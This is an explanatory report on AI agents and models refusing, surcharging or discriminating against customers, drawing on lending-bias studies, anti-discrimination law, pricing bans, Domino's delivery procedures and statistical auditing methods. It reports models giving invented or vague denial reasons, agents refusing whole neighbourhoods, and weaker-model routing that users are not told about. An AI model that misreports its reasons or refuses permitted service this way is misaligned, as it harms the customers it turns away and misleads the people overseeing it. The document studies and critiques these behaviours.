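*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents in five US states. The study matched each neighbourhood with a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The models decided on each application twice, once with each neighbourhood. Only two lines about the neighbourhood changed, while the applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same.

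Llama-3.1-8B denied applications significantly more often when they came with a minority neighbourhood than when the same applications came with a white one, in all 15 combinations of state and ethnic group. The gap was largest for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it denied 54.7% of the applications, compared with 34.0% for the white-neighbourhood versions. A Llama model adapted for finance and Qwen2.5-7B had smaller gaps. Mistral-7B had almost none, and denied 20.9% of both versions of those New York applications.

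One of the two lines that changed gave the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage. The paper describes this as a test of proxies, but it tests how models use racial information stated in the prompt. It can't show how much they would infer from a street name or ZIP code alone. The other line gave the neighbourhood's income relative to the metropolitan area. The matches weren't exact, so small income differences may explain a little of the gap.

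The models also had little other information, because the applications contained no credit scores, savings or job histories. Phelps's weighted sum would therefore put less weight on individual evidence and more on the neighbourhood. The researchers accept that the missing information may have inflated the gaps. Real lenders had also turned down all of these applications, so nobody knows which applicants would have repaid. The gaps show that the models were inconsistent, but not which of two conflicting answers was better.

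### Higher interest rates

The closest evidence on surcharges comes from Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked models whether to approve each loan and what interest rate to charge. They see the task as a useful test for other financial services, such as automated advice, though they don't expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf chatbot for underwriting.

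Their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, treated Black applicants worse than white applicants whose applications were otherwise identical:

| Applicant's credit score | Gap in approvals | Gap in interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Low | 13.3 points | 0.47 points |

On a 30-year loan of $300,000 at 7%, an extra 0.35 percentage points of interest costs about $71 a month. Black applicants would have needed credit scores about 52 points higher than white applicants to be approved as often, and about 22 points higher to get the same interest rate. The prompt stated the applicant's race, but gaps also appeared when the researchers instead gave a name or a city with a larger or smaller Black population. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns.

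Higher risk doesn't seem to justify the higher rates. In records of real loans, Bowen and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white borrowers in how often they fell behind on payments. The records cover only borrowers whom lenders approved, not those they rejected. Among approved borrowers, a lender following the model's advice would have charged Black customers more for loans that performed about as well, and a rival could have won those customers with a fairer rate.

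Human lenders may treat applicants more evenly than these models did. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that observable risk factors explain most of the racial gap in denials, leaving one to two percentage points. Risk factors missing from the data explain at least some of the rest. These results are not directly comparable with those of Bowen and colleagues, who changed the race on a single application, whereas the mortgage paper compares different people with similar records. But the two studies give no reason to expect that replacing a loan officer with a language model would by itself make lending fairer.

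### Reasons for a denial

US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, so Agarwal and colleagues had the models choose from nine standard reasons, including too much debt, insufficient collateral and "Other". They then compared the reasons each model gave for applications it had denied in both versions.

Mistral had almost no gap in denial rates between neighbourhoods, but it had the largest gaps in the number of reasons it gave, which a comparison of denial rates alone would have missed. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons, compared with 2.56 for the same applicants in a white neighbourhood. It chose "Other" for 51.3% of applicants in the Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% in the white one. An applicant who learns that their debts are too high can pay some off or show that the figure is wrong, but "Other" gives them nothing to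 fix or dispute.

Many of the reasons the models gave had no basis in the application. The finance model cited credit history in 52.6% of its denials for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% for white neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit information. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often for minority neighbourhoods, even though the loans were the same size relative to the property's value.

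The models' reasons also matched the real lenders' reasons poorly, so the models were apparently not just copying the lenders' habits. In three of the four models, the match was usually slightly worse for the minority versions.

Reasons like these are poor evidence of how a model reached its decision. They still matter because a lender may pass them on to a customer, who may then spend months repairing a credit record that played no part in the decision. A lender could use ordinary software to reject any reason that the application doesn't support. A shop could run a similar check before its agent tells a customer that an order failed because of their "account history". The check would catch invented reasons but wouldn't stop an agent from choosing a vague one.

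### Telling a model to be fair

Agarwal and colleagues also tried three instructions meant to reduce bias: follow fair-lending law, ignore the neighbourhood, and act as a fair-lending examiner. The table shows how much higher each model's denial rate was for the minority version, in percentage points, averaged over the 15 combinations of state and group.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Finance Llama | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
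|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Follow the law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as an examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood more than halved its gap. The same instruction barely narrowed the finance model's gap and slightly widened Qwen's. Asking the models to act as examiners widened the gap in three of the four models.

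The instructions also changed the reasons the models gave. Llama-3.1-8B had cited credit history about equally for both kinds of neighbourhood, but with any of the three instructions it cited it more often for minority neighbourhoods. When Qwen was told to follow fair-lending law, it gave applicants in Black neighbourhoods in Illinois fewer reasons than before, and fewer than it gave the white versions. This was not necessarily an improvement, because it chose "Other" for 68.1% of these applicants, up from 61.1% without the instruction. For the white versions, that share fell from 46.2% to 41.7%.

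Bowen and colleagues had more success with GPT-4 Turbo. When they told it to "use no bias", the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 points to 0.14, or from about $71 a month to $28 on the example loan. An operator who checked only approvals would miss the remaining gap in rates.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ. GPT-4 Turbo is a more capable model, and the applications it evaluated included credit scores. Agarwal and colleagues also used a prompt format that most of their models hadn't trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. An operator who wants to rely on such an instruction has to test it on their own model and task. Deleting the minority share from the prompt would be a better first step than asking the model to ignore it, although names and cities could still reveal some of the same information.

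### A weaker model instead of a refusal

An AI company can also answer a suspicious request with a less capable model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The user still gets an answer, but it may be worse than the one another user would get. Amazon degraded service in a similar way when it switched to slower carriers in two Washington ZIP codes.

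The case for routing flagged requests to a weaker model, instead of refusing them, is strongest when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and a filter catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would then flag 9,999 harmless requests, about 99% of everything it flags. If the company refused every flagged request, all of those harmless ones would go unanswered. With routing, many of those users would get a good enough answer, and the weaker model would presumably be less help to someone planning an attack.

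These numbers are invented, and the real balance depends on the filter's false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it diverts. A filter that flags 1% of requests on average might flag far more from chemistry students or from people writing in a second language, so the company should publish the rate by subject and language.

Users can easily miss this kind of degraded service because they may assume that a mediocre answer means the question was hard, whereas after a refusal they can complain or try another company. Telling users about the switch would solve this problem, but it would also help attackers learn what triggers the filter.

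Without such a notice, outsiders would struggle to detect routing from the quality of the answers, because quality also varies with the user's writing. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) gave 34 open models versions of the same writing requests in more and less fluent English. The models' answers mirrored the vocabulary and style of the requests, though not their spelling mistakes, and the least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent. A tester who sees a non-native speaker get a weak reply would therefore need to know which model wrote it before blaming a safety filter.

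## When an agent may protect itself at a customer's expense

A US business may turn a customer away for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid, and it usually doesn't have to show that the reason was good. For example, an operator would be foolish to let its agent refuse everyone with an odd house number, but it probably wouldn't be breaking the law. The law mainly limits refusals based on a protected trait such as race. It is much less consistent about neutral rules that happen to burden one group more than another.

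### What the law forbids

Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles everyone to equal service in hotels, restaurants, petrol stations and places of entertainment, regardless of race, colour, religion or national origin. It doesn't list ordinary shops, so an online shop's delivery agent may fall outside a law that covers a restaurant's agent. A law from 1866 gives people of every race the same right to make contracts. It covers shops, but a customer who sues under it must prove that the shop would have served her if not for her race. Most states and many local governments have similar or broader laws, according to Domino's *Delivery Area Security Procedure Manual*, which the chain wrote for stores that want to stop delivering to an area.

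A neutral rule can still be challenged for its disparate impact. In US housing law, such a challenge follows three steps that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote into its rules in 2013. The complainant first has to show that the rule burdens a protected group more than others. The business then has to prove that the rule is necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest. Even if it does, the complainant can win by identifying another way to serve that interest with a smaller discriminatory effect.

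Suppose a law like this covered the delivery shop, and most people in the area with the 6% risk were Black. A resident could easily show that refusing orders there burdens Black customers more than others. The shop could answer that it loses $1.04 on an average order from a new customer there. The resident might then propose that the courier hand over each parcel at the door in exchange for a code. If this halved the risk to 3% and cost the shop 50 cents an order, the shop would earn an average of 98 cents an order after that cost, and it could no longer argue that it had to refuse.

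EU law applies a comparable test to all goods and services offered to the public. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless it has a legitimate aim and uses means that are appropriate and necessary. Once a customer presents facts that suggest discrimination, the business must prove that its practice was lawful.

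The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to a company's self-protection in *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity supplier had put the meters in a mainly Roma district six or seven metres up, because of tampering and illegal connections. Elsewhere it put them low enough to read. A shopkeeper in the district complained that she couldn't check her bills. She wasn't Roma, but the court held that the directive protected her too, since she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours.

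The court accepted that preventing fraud and protecting the network were legitimate aims. It left the final decision to the Bulgarian court, but indicated that the practice seemed disproportionate even if nothing else would have worked, because it stigmatised everyone in the district, including people who had never tampered with a meter. An agent that refuses a whole neighbourhood because of parcel theft has the same problem. Under this reasoning, accurate theft figures would show that the shop had a legitimate aim, but would not by themselves justify the refusals.

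### Lending after July 2026

US lenders faced a disparate-impact test of their own until this year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending. In April 2026, it removed the "effects test" from those rules and stated that there is no disparate-impact liability under the Act, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The CFPB's official notice gives 21 July 2026 as the effective date. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including choosing a proxy to exclude a protected group.

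The change rests on the Bureau's interpretation of the Act, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not agree with that interpretation. But the Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. So a lender has little reason to fear a federal disparate-impact claim under the Act while the rule stands.

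Federal disparate-impact claims are still possible for home loans, because the Fair Housing Act covers those separately. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts that the rule will have its biggest effects in credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small-business credit. State laws that recognise disparate impact also still apply. A lender using the language models that denied more mortgage applications when the neighbourhood had more minority residents could therefore still face federal claims. For an agent that offers payment plans at checkout, the main legal risk would come from state law.

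The housing rules may also change, because HUD (2026) proposed in January to withdraw its disparate-impact regulations. According to NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*, the department wants to leave the question to the courts. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so companies could still be liable if HUD withdrew its regulations and the test they contain.

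Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* argues that the federal rule is being scaled back just as AI makes this kind of discrimination "easier to produce and harder to prove". It is plausible that AI makes discrimination easier to produce, since an agent can find a proxy that no manager thought of. Whether it is harder to prove depends on whether outsiders can query the agent.

### Bans on personalised prices

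In 2026, several US states and cities also restricted surveillance pricing, their lawmakers' term for using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. This differs from dynamic pricing, in which a price changes over time but everyone sees the same one, as the retail analyst Neil Saunders explains in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026).

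Seattle passed a ban on surveillance pricing in October. New York City's council followed on 12 November by 44 votes to 5 (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Under its bill, the city could fine a business up to $1,000 for each violation. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supports the ban (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*), but the bill was still waiting for his signature in early December (intro.nyc, 2026, *NYC Council Introduction 891*). Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey already have narrower bans that focus on food. New Jersey's governor signed one on groceries in July (ABC7 New York, 2026, *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey*).

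The examples behind these laws concern how much a customer will pay and have little to do with risk. The New York council cited a television whose price in Target's app changed by $100 depending on whether the shopper was inside the store. It also cited a whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone battery was low. But a law against using personal data to set prices can also prohibit prices based on what a customer costs to serve.

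New York State's One Fair Price Act would do that. The legislature passed it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to act on it, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). She had not signed it by mid-November. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), exempts insurers, prices based on creditworthiness, and prices that federal or state law requires or expressly authorises, but it has no general exemption for cost or risk.

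It does let sellers use some location data. As Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026) explains, a location that the customer knowingly shares doesn't count as personal data if the seller uses it to work out trip time and mileage, or to assess local supply and demand. For the delivery shop, the bill would probably work like this:

| What the shop's agent does | Probable result under the state bill |
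|---|---|
| Adds $1.11 because of thefts near the customer's address | Illegal |
| Raises the fee where few couriers are available | Legal |
| Charges more because of a poor credit report | Legal |
| Gives a published discount after 13 orders | Legal, if everyone who qualifies gets it and the shop uses only its own purchase records |
| Refuses the order | Outside the bill |

The second row leaves a large gap. If couriers avoid a street because they are afraid of it, the shop can't charge residents more for the danger, but it can charge them more for the resulting shortage of couriers. The exemption for creditworthiness could also tempt an operator to use credit history as a stand-in for theft risk, even though credit history may predict theft badly.

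The rule in the last row could hurt the customers the bill is supposed to protect. As with any price cap, a shop that can't add $1.11 to a new customer's order may refuse the order instead. The discount is a better option. The shop can raise its normal price slightly for everyone and reward customers who build up a record, so the price depends on what they have done rather than where they live.

New York City's position is less clear. The bill introduced in May exempted price differences tied to the cost of providing goods or services (New York City Council, 2026). The summary of the version that passed mentions exemptions only for genuine discounts and "certain regulated activity". An operator shouldn't assume that a theft surcharge would count as either.

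Businesses mostly object that customers will lose their discounts under the bans. An Uber spokesperson told Kim that small restaurants would find it harder to reach customers, while the council's speaker, Julie Menin, said that discounts would be unaffected. Partnership for New York City's *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) warns that firms facing two different sets of rules would drop all pricing that uses customer data. That would hurt customers who now get good offers, but this objection has little bearing on risk surcharges, which neither side discusses much. Consumer Reports (2026) supports the state bill but wants tighter wording on discrimination by location.

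### How Domino's agreed to limit deliveries

In 1998, an African American resident of Fayetteville, North Carolina, alleged that a Domino's store had refused to deliver to her because of her race. The US Justice Department investigated whether the chain had a pattern of discrimination, and in 2000 the two sides agreed on how its stores should decide whether to limit deliveries. According to the *Agreement Between the United States and Domino's Pizza LLC*, the government reached no conclusion on whether Domino's had broken the law, and Domino's denied that it had. There was no lawsuit, so the agreement records what the department considered reasonable but has not been tested in court.

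The manual allows a store to limit deliveries only for "documented and legitimate concerns", and never because of race or another protected trait. An employee who thinks an area is unsafe calls a company hotline. The caller has to name the specific area, explain the worry, and suggest anything that might allow deliveries to continue.

An investigator then collects incident reports, injury claims and police figures, and looks at other companies' experience in the area. The manual recommends walking through the area by day and again in the evening, and suggests interviewing police officers, taxi drivers, florists' couriers, rubbish collectors and local leaders. Meanwhile, a supervisor checks whether the store trains its staff properly in safety and tries to hire people from the area.

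A committee of senior managers, safety staff and a company lawyer makes the decision. The Justice Department (2000) said when it announced the policy that limits require evidence of current criminal activity and must apply only to the area where safety is a concern. The company must review each limit at least once a year and keep the records until three months after the limit ends.

The process is faster in an emergency. After an injury, several incidents at one location or a serious threat, whoever is running the shift can immediately suspend deliveries to the dangerous area. That person must tell a supervisor as soon as possible, and no later than 9 a.m. the next day.

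Domino's also tells staff how to speak to the people they turn away, because "the person calling in to place an order is not the cause" of the trouble. Staff are to say that the store doesn't currently deliver to the address and offer a call back to discuss it. They must not use terms such as "red zone". The store should sometimes consider a special offer for customers who collect their food.

The procedure has weak points. It sets no threshold, and the manual leaves open whether one serious incident is enough. One passage allows limits for "other business concerns" as well as safety, a phrase that could cover almost any reason. Investigators may also record employees' feelings about working in an area, which can include prejudice. Nobody from the neighbourhood sits on the committee, and a customer gets a phone call but no formal appeal.

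The manual was also fully binding on only about one in seven Domino's stores, fewer than the announcement suggests. Domino's had about 650 company stores, which had to follow it in full, and 3,900 franchises, for which it was only guidance. Franchises still had to investigate systematically before limiting deliveries and could not consider race.

### Which steps an agent could follow

An AI agent could do much of this work more reliably than a busy shift manager, because it wouldn't forget an annual review or lose a file. But some steps require someone to visit the street, and others require someone who can be held accountable for the decision.

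| Step | What an agent could do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a concern | Group incidents by street and hour, and ask couriers for missing details | Describing what happened |
| Investigate | Gather records and police figures, and contact other businesses | Visiting the area and judging whether a frightening story is typical |
| Decide | Propose the smallest limit and list the alternatives | Approving the limit and taking responsibility for it |
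| Respond to an emergency | Suspend deliveries to one block for a few hours and alert a manager | Confirming, narrowing or lifting the suspension |
| Keep records and review | Store the evidence and lift the limit on a set date | Deciding whether new evidence justifies another term |
| Tell the customer | Give the reason and offer an alternative | Hearing an appeal |

Excluding race is harder for an agent than the manual suggests. Domino's can tell committee members not to consider it and discipline anyone who does. An agent given the same instruction may still rely on a proxy for race, so the operator has to check which areas it proposes to limit and compare them with areas that have similar incidents but a different racial makeup.

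An agent's emergency powers are also broader than a shift manager's, because it can suspend deliveries across a city rather than from one store. If it covers 3,000 small areas and each has a 1% chance per day of triggering a suspension, a manager would find about 30 suspensions waiting for approval at 9 a.m. and would probably approve most of them without much thought. The manual sets no end date for an emergency suspension, so a careless approval could leave a block without service until the annual review. An agent's suspensions should therefore lapse within a day or so unless a person renews them.

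### Four views of what an operator owes a customer

The law leaves a lot undecided, including almost everything about cases where an agent refuses an honest customer for a reason unrelated to a protected trait. People who argue about these cases tend to start from one of four ideas.

**Freedom to choose customers.** On this view, a shop owner who would bear the loss may decide whether to take the risk. A small shop might not survive a run of thefts, and its owner knows its finances better than a regulator does. The owner also shouldn't need a lawyer to turn down a $20 order. If the owner is too cautious, a competitor can serve the customers they turn away.

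Leaving each operator free to refuse a customer works only while a competitor exists and judges differently. Under segregation, Black travellers in the American South could face one refusal after another, because custom and law discouraged owners from serving them. Agents built on the same model could all refuse the same customer without any shared hostility, which weakens the case for leaving the decision to each operator.

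Supporters of pricing by true cost would rather charge the new customer $1.11 more than turn her away. She gets her parcel, other customers don't subsidise her delivery, and a high fee shows where a locker would be worth building. A surcharge also lets her decide whether to go ahead. The corresponding principle in insurance is actuarial fairness.

The problem is that the customer pays for a cost the thief causes. She hasn't made the street dangerous, and she may live there because she can't afford to move. Someone who is poor partly because of past redlining would pay a fee that redlining helped create. Lawmakers sometimes reject even accurate prices for reasons like this. Since December 2012, for example, EU insurers have not been allowed to charge new customers different premiums based on sex, although sex predicts some claims.

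Innkeepers and public carriers traditionally had a duty to serve anyone who could pay, while most other traders could choose their customers. The reasoning was that a traveller refused at night has nowhere else to go. The same reasoning arguably now applies to delivery for people who can't drive or who live far from a shop. Extending the duty to delivery would also cost little if it bound every shop and all customers shared the cost, which was about five cents an order in the earlier example.

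Small firms can't always spread a loss, and a strict duty to serve could lead them to stop delivering. It would also protect customers who steal. Even innkeepers could turn away a guest who was violent or wouldn't pay, so most versions of the duty allow exceptions for conduct. The question is then how much proof an exception needs.

A courier shouldn't have to risk an assault so that a customer can have a parcel tonight. US law requires employers to protect employees from recognised serious hazards, but many delivery app couriers are independent contractors and don't get that protection.

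If courier safety always took priority over service, there would be no deliveries, because every trip carries some risk of a crash. An operator who puts safety first should at least do so consistently. If the agent sends couriers out on icy roads but refuses a neighbourhood where the chance of injury is lower, safety can't be the real reason for the refusal. The ride-hailing studies also suggest that prejudice most easily influences decisions based on fear. Some couriers would rather make the trip and earn the fee, so they may not want the agent to refuse on their behalf.

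The last two views conflict less often than they seem to. Delivering to a locker or in the morning can satisfy both, because a duty to serve doesn't have to mean sending someone alone to a doorstep at midnight. The views conflict when every safe way to deliver costs more than the operator can recover.

### What AI developers tell their models

An agent built on a commercial model also follows rules that its developer wrote. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have. Under the constitution, Claude should treat an operator's instructions roughly as an employee treats a manager's, and follow a restrictive instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets.

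Operators can limit how Claude helps a user but can't turn it against that user's basic interests. Whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. It should also refuse to take part in illegal discrimination against them. The constitution says needless refusals have real downsides and warns against assuming bad intent on little evidence. If a user states a harmful purpose, Claude may decline a request it would normally help with and stay wary for the rest of the conversation.

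OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The December 2025 version ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. The model should assume good intentions, treat similar cases consistently and avoid unjust bias. It must not act illegally. OpenAI also tells it not to adopt goals of its own, including self-preservation. An agent following that rule may protect its operator because the operator asked, but may not protect itself for its own sake.

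These rules settle the easy cases. If an operator tells its agent to refuse customers with Hispanic surnames, either document gives the model grounds to decline the instruction. If the operator lists two ZIP codes it doesn't serve, a Claude agent would probably comply, since there could be an ordinary business reason, but it should tell the customer that it can't deliver there. Being told this would have helped the Amazon customers in Washington, who got misleading answers when they complained.

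An instruction to keep losses down is a harder case because it leaves the agent to choose whom to refuse. Neither document sets a level of risk that justifies a refusal or explains how to divide a loss between an operator and an honest customer. Operators have to supply those rules themselves, but the experiments with fairness instructions suggest that putting them in the prompt is not enough to make a model follow them.

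### Ending an abusive conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end conversations in its consumer apps. The feature is meant for rare cases of persistent abuse or repeated harmful requests, such as requests for sexual content involving children. Claude should use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to end the chat. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation when someone may be in immediate danger of harming themselves or others.

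Anthropic introduced the feature mainly for the model's possible benefit. The company says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but in tests before release the model showed a consistent aversion to harmful tasks and a pattern of apparent distress. Anthropic considered the feature an easy precaution in case the model's welfare matters. It is one of the few real examples of an agent protecting itself rather than its operator.

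The feature responds to what a user has done in the conversation, not to a prediction based on nationality, address or writing style. Users know which messages triggered it. They can start a new chat at once, or edit an earlier message and continue from there, so a mistake does them little harm. A person refused because of their postcode has usually done nothing to cause the refusal and can't change what triggered it.

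A shop could copy the method, but it would have to separate the conversation from the service. A customer who swears at the agent may have been waiting three weeks for a refund. The agent can stop replying to insults, but it should pass the refund request to a person and leave the order unchanged. The operator would also need to check which customers the agent flags as abusive, since a model can mistake blunt phrasing in a second language for abuse.

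### Back to the delivery

The customer from the 6% area has placed her first order with the shop. Under a reasonable procedure, the agent would consider her conduct before the area's average, choose the mildest response that works, give her a reason and a way to appeal, and set an end date for any restriction.

Conduct has to mean something the customer did. Suppose an established customer in the same area has reported three missing parcels in 50 orders. An honest customer there should expect three losses at the area's 6% rate, compared with one in the 2% area. An agent that counted the three reports as evidence of fraud would again be judging her by the area's average. Reading out the code at the door and then claiming the parcel never came would be much better evidence of fraud.

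For the new customer, who has no record, the agent can use the area's average to choose a precaution instead of refusing her. The delivery code would reduce the risk to 3% and earn the shop 98 cents an order. A locker might reduce the risk to 1% and earn the shop $3.16, but suppose that having to collect the parcel lowers the delivery's value to her from $6 to $3. By insisting on the locker, the shop would earn $2.18 an order more than with the code, and she would lose $2.85. An agent told to maximise profit would choose the locker, while one told to use the mildest effective response would choose the code, because the shop already makes money with it.

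The agent should tell her why. It could explain that parcels have gone missing nearby, that the shop asks every new customer in the area for a code, and that it isn't judging her. She should be able to appeal to a person who can change the outcome, and to offer evidence the agent lacks, such as a locked lobby or a parcel box. If the shop suspects a customer of fraud, it may have to withhold details of how it detects fraud, but it can still tell the customer which claim it disputes.

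Restrictions on the area might expire after 90 days unless new incidents justify them. But while everyone uses a code, the shop can't tell how many parcels would disappear without one. So when the period ends, it could drop the requirement for some orders and compare losses. A restriction based on proven fraud can reasonably last longer, but it should also end.

If someone robbed a courier on a customer's street last night, the agent could suspend deliveries to that block until morning and alert a manager, but it shouldn't suspend the whole postcode. The manager could then allow daytime deliveries or a locker while someone investigates, and ask the couriers what they would accept.

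People holding any of the four views could accept most of this when a cheap precaution exists. They part ways when none does:

| View | New customer at 6% risk, no workable precaution | Customer with several proven false claims | Courier robbed on the street last night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to choose | The shop may refuse | The shop may refuse | The shop may refuse |
| True cost | Charge $1.11 more | Charge for the risk, or refuse if no price covers it | Charge for a second courier |
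| Duty to serve | Serve, and spread the loss over all customers | Refuse only after a fair hearing | Offer another way to get the parcel |
| Workers' safety | No objection to serving | No objection to serving, unless the customer is also violent | Suspend until the danger has been checked |

If better data showed that the area's true rate is 3%, all sides would agree that the shop should serve the new customer. But if the rate really is 6%, data can't settle who should pay, because a shop that spreads the $1.04 over its other customers is also charging people who didn't cause the thefts.

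## How to audit refusals and surcharges

A shop may promise that its agent uses the mildest response that works. A customer whose order the agent refuses can't tell whether the shop kept that promise, because she sees only her own order. An outsider can send the agent test orders, or compare its decisions with what happened afterwards. An auditor can also read the records if the operator cooperates. Someone using any of these methods can still mistake a biased agent for a fair one, or the reverse.

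### Sending matched orders

In a paired test of the shop's agent, the tester might change only the customer's name and keep the basket, payment method, account age, address and hour the same. The first order might affect how the agent handles the next one, so the tester should choose at random which version goes first.

The names need to be chosen carefully because a name can suggest social class as well as race. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) draws on fictitious job applications to large US companies. The researchers picked surnames that were common nationally and highly specific to one race, and gave each applicant a random education and work history. When Morla and colleagues checked how their names were perceived, the intended race was almost perfectly clear, and the perceived class varied with it. A difference in treatment between two names may therefore be a reaction to class,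 race or both. Using richer- and poorer-sounding names for each race would help to separate the two effects.

The effect of an address is harder to test because moving the order to another street also changes the theft risk, the distance from the depot and the number of couriers nearby. The tester has to find pairs of addresses that are similar in all these ways but have different kinds of residents, and poor matches make the result less reliable.

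The tester should record more than refusals, because an agent can accept both orders but charge one customer $1.11 more, ask her for ID, pick a slower carrier or give her a vaguer explanation. Morla and colleagues also recorded whether a model asked for more information before deciding.

Software that counts refusals needs checking by hand. Haq and Saldías had people review 504 responses that their keyword search had sorted. By one reviewer's count, the search found 168 of 171 refusals and labeled no other responses as refusals. The researchers counted requests for clarification as refusals because the model was supposed to answer in one sentence. A shop's auditor should count these requests separately, since the customer can still reply and get her parcel.

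### How many orders to send

A small test can easily miss a real gap. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of requests needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a gap when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does exist. The tester needs about 325 requests per group to detect a gap between refusal rates of 8% and 3%, and about 5,300 per group to detect a gap between 4% and 3%.

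The 2017 ride-hailing experiment in Washington had about 390 requests per group, enough to detect the large off-peak gap in cancellations. Detecting a gap as small as the one observed at peak times would have taken about 2,600 requests per group, so the experiment could neither establish nor rule out a peak-time gap.

Surcharges can be easier to detect than refusals because every quote includes a price. If delivery fees have a standard deviation of $3, about 115 quotes per group are enough to detect an average difference of $1.11.

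These figures assume that each request provides new information. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for asking a model the same question many times, warns that repeated answers from one model are not independent. Suppose a tester sends 16 different orders 20 times each, for a total of 320 requests. If the correlation between answers to the same order is 0.5, those requests measure the overall refusal rate about as precisely as 30 different orders would. The tester should vary the baskets, customers and addresses before repeating any of them.

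A tester can also send fewer requests by using earlier answers to choose the next ones. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tested this on a hate-speech detector that the researchers had deliberately made biased. Their method estimated the gap between groups to within the target error after 144 to 256 queries on average, while ordinary sampling needed several thousand. The detector was an easy case, though, because its bias was so large. The researchers also knew the right label for each comment, and nobody has such a label for an order that the shop refused.

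When a regulator has many shops to check, an average can hide the worst ones. An average gap of one percentage point across 100 shops could mean a one-point gap at each, or a ten-point gap at ten of them and none at the other 90. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) found that discrimination varied widely between jobs and developed methods for deciding which employers to investigate. A regulator could similarly send a few hundred test orders to each shop, then concentrate on the most suspicious shops.

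### Comparing the pairs

Suppose the tester sends 400 pairs of orders, each with one Black-sounding and one white-sounding name.

| | White-sounding name refused | White-sounding name served |
|---|---|---|
| Black-sounding name refused | 4 | 28 |
| Black-sounding name served | 8 | 360 |

The refusal rates are 8% and 3%. McNemar's test looks only at the 36 pairs in which the answers differed. If the name had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test calculates:

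z = (28 − 8) / √(28 + 8) = 3.33

A value that far from zero would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. The other 364 pairs don't show which name the agent favours.

When few pairs differ, the choice of McNemar test can change the result. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example in which eight of 21 children changed status, seven in the same direction. The usual formula gives a p-value of 0.034 and the exact version gives 0.070, so only the first is below 5%. They recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which gives 0.039. In all 9,595 scenarios they tried, its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, while the exact test was so conservative that it often missed real differences.

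Pairing can also reduce the number of requests, by an amount that depends on how strongly the two answers in each pair correlate. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared language models on the same benchmark questions and found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired formula. In the shop example, the correlation is only about 0.16, so pairing would cut the number of requests by about a sixth.

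### Random answers and many comparisons

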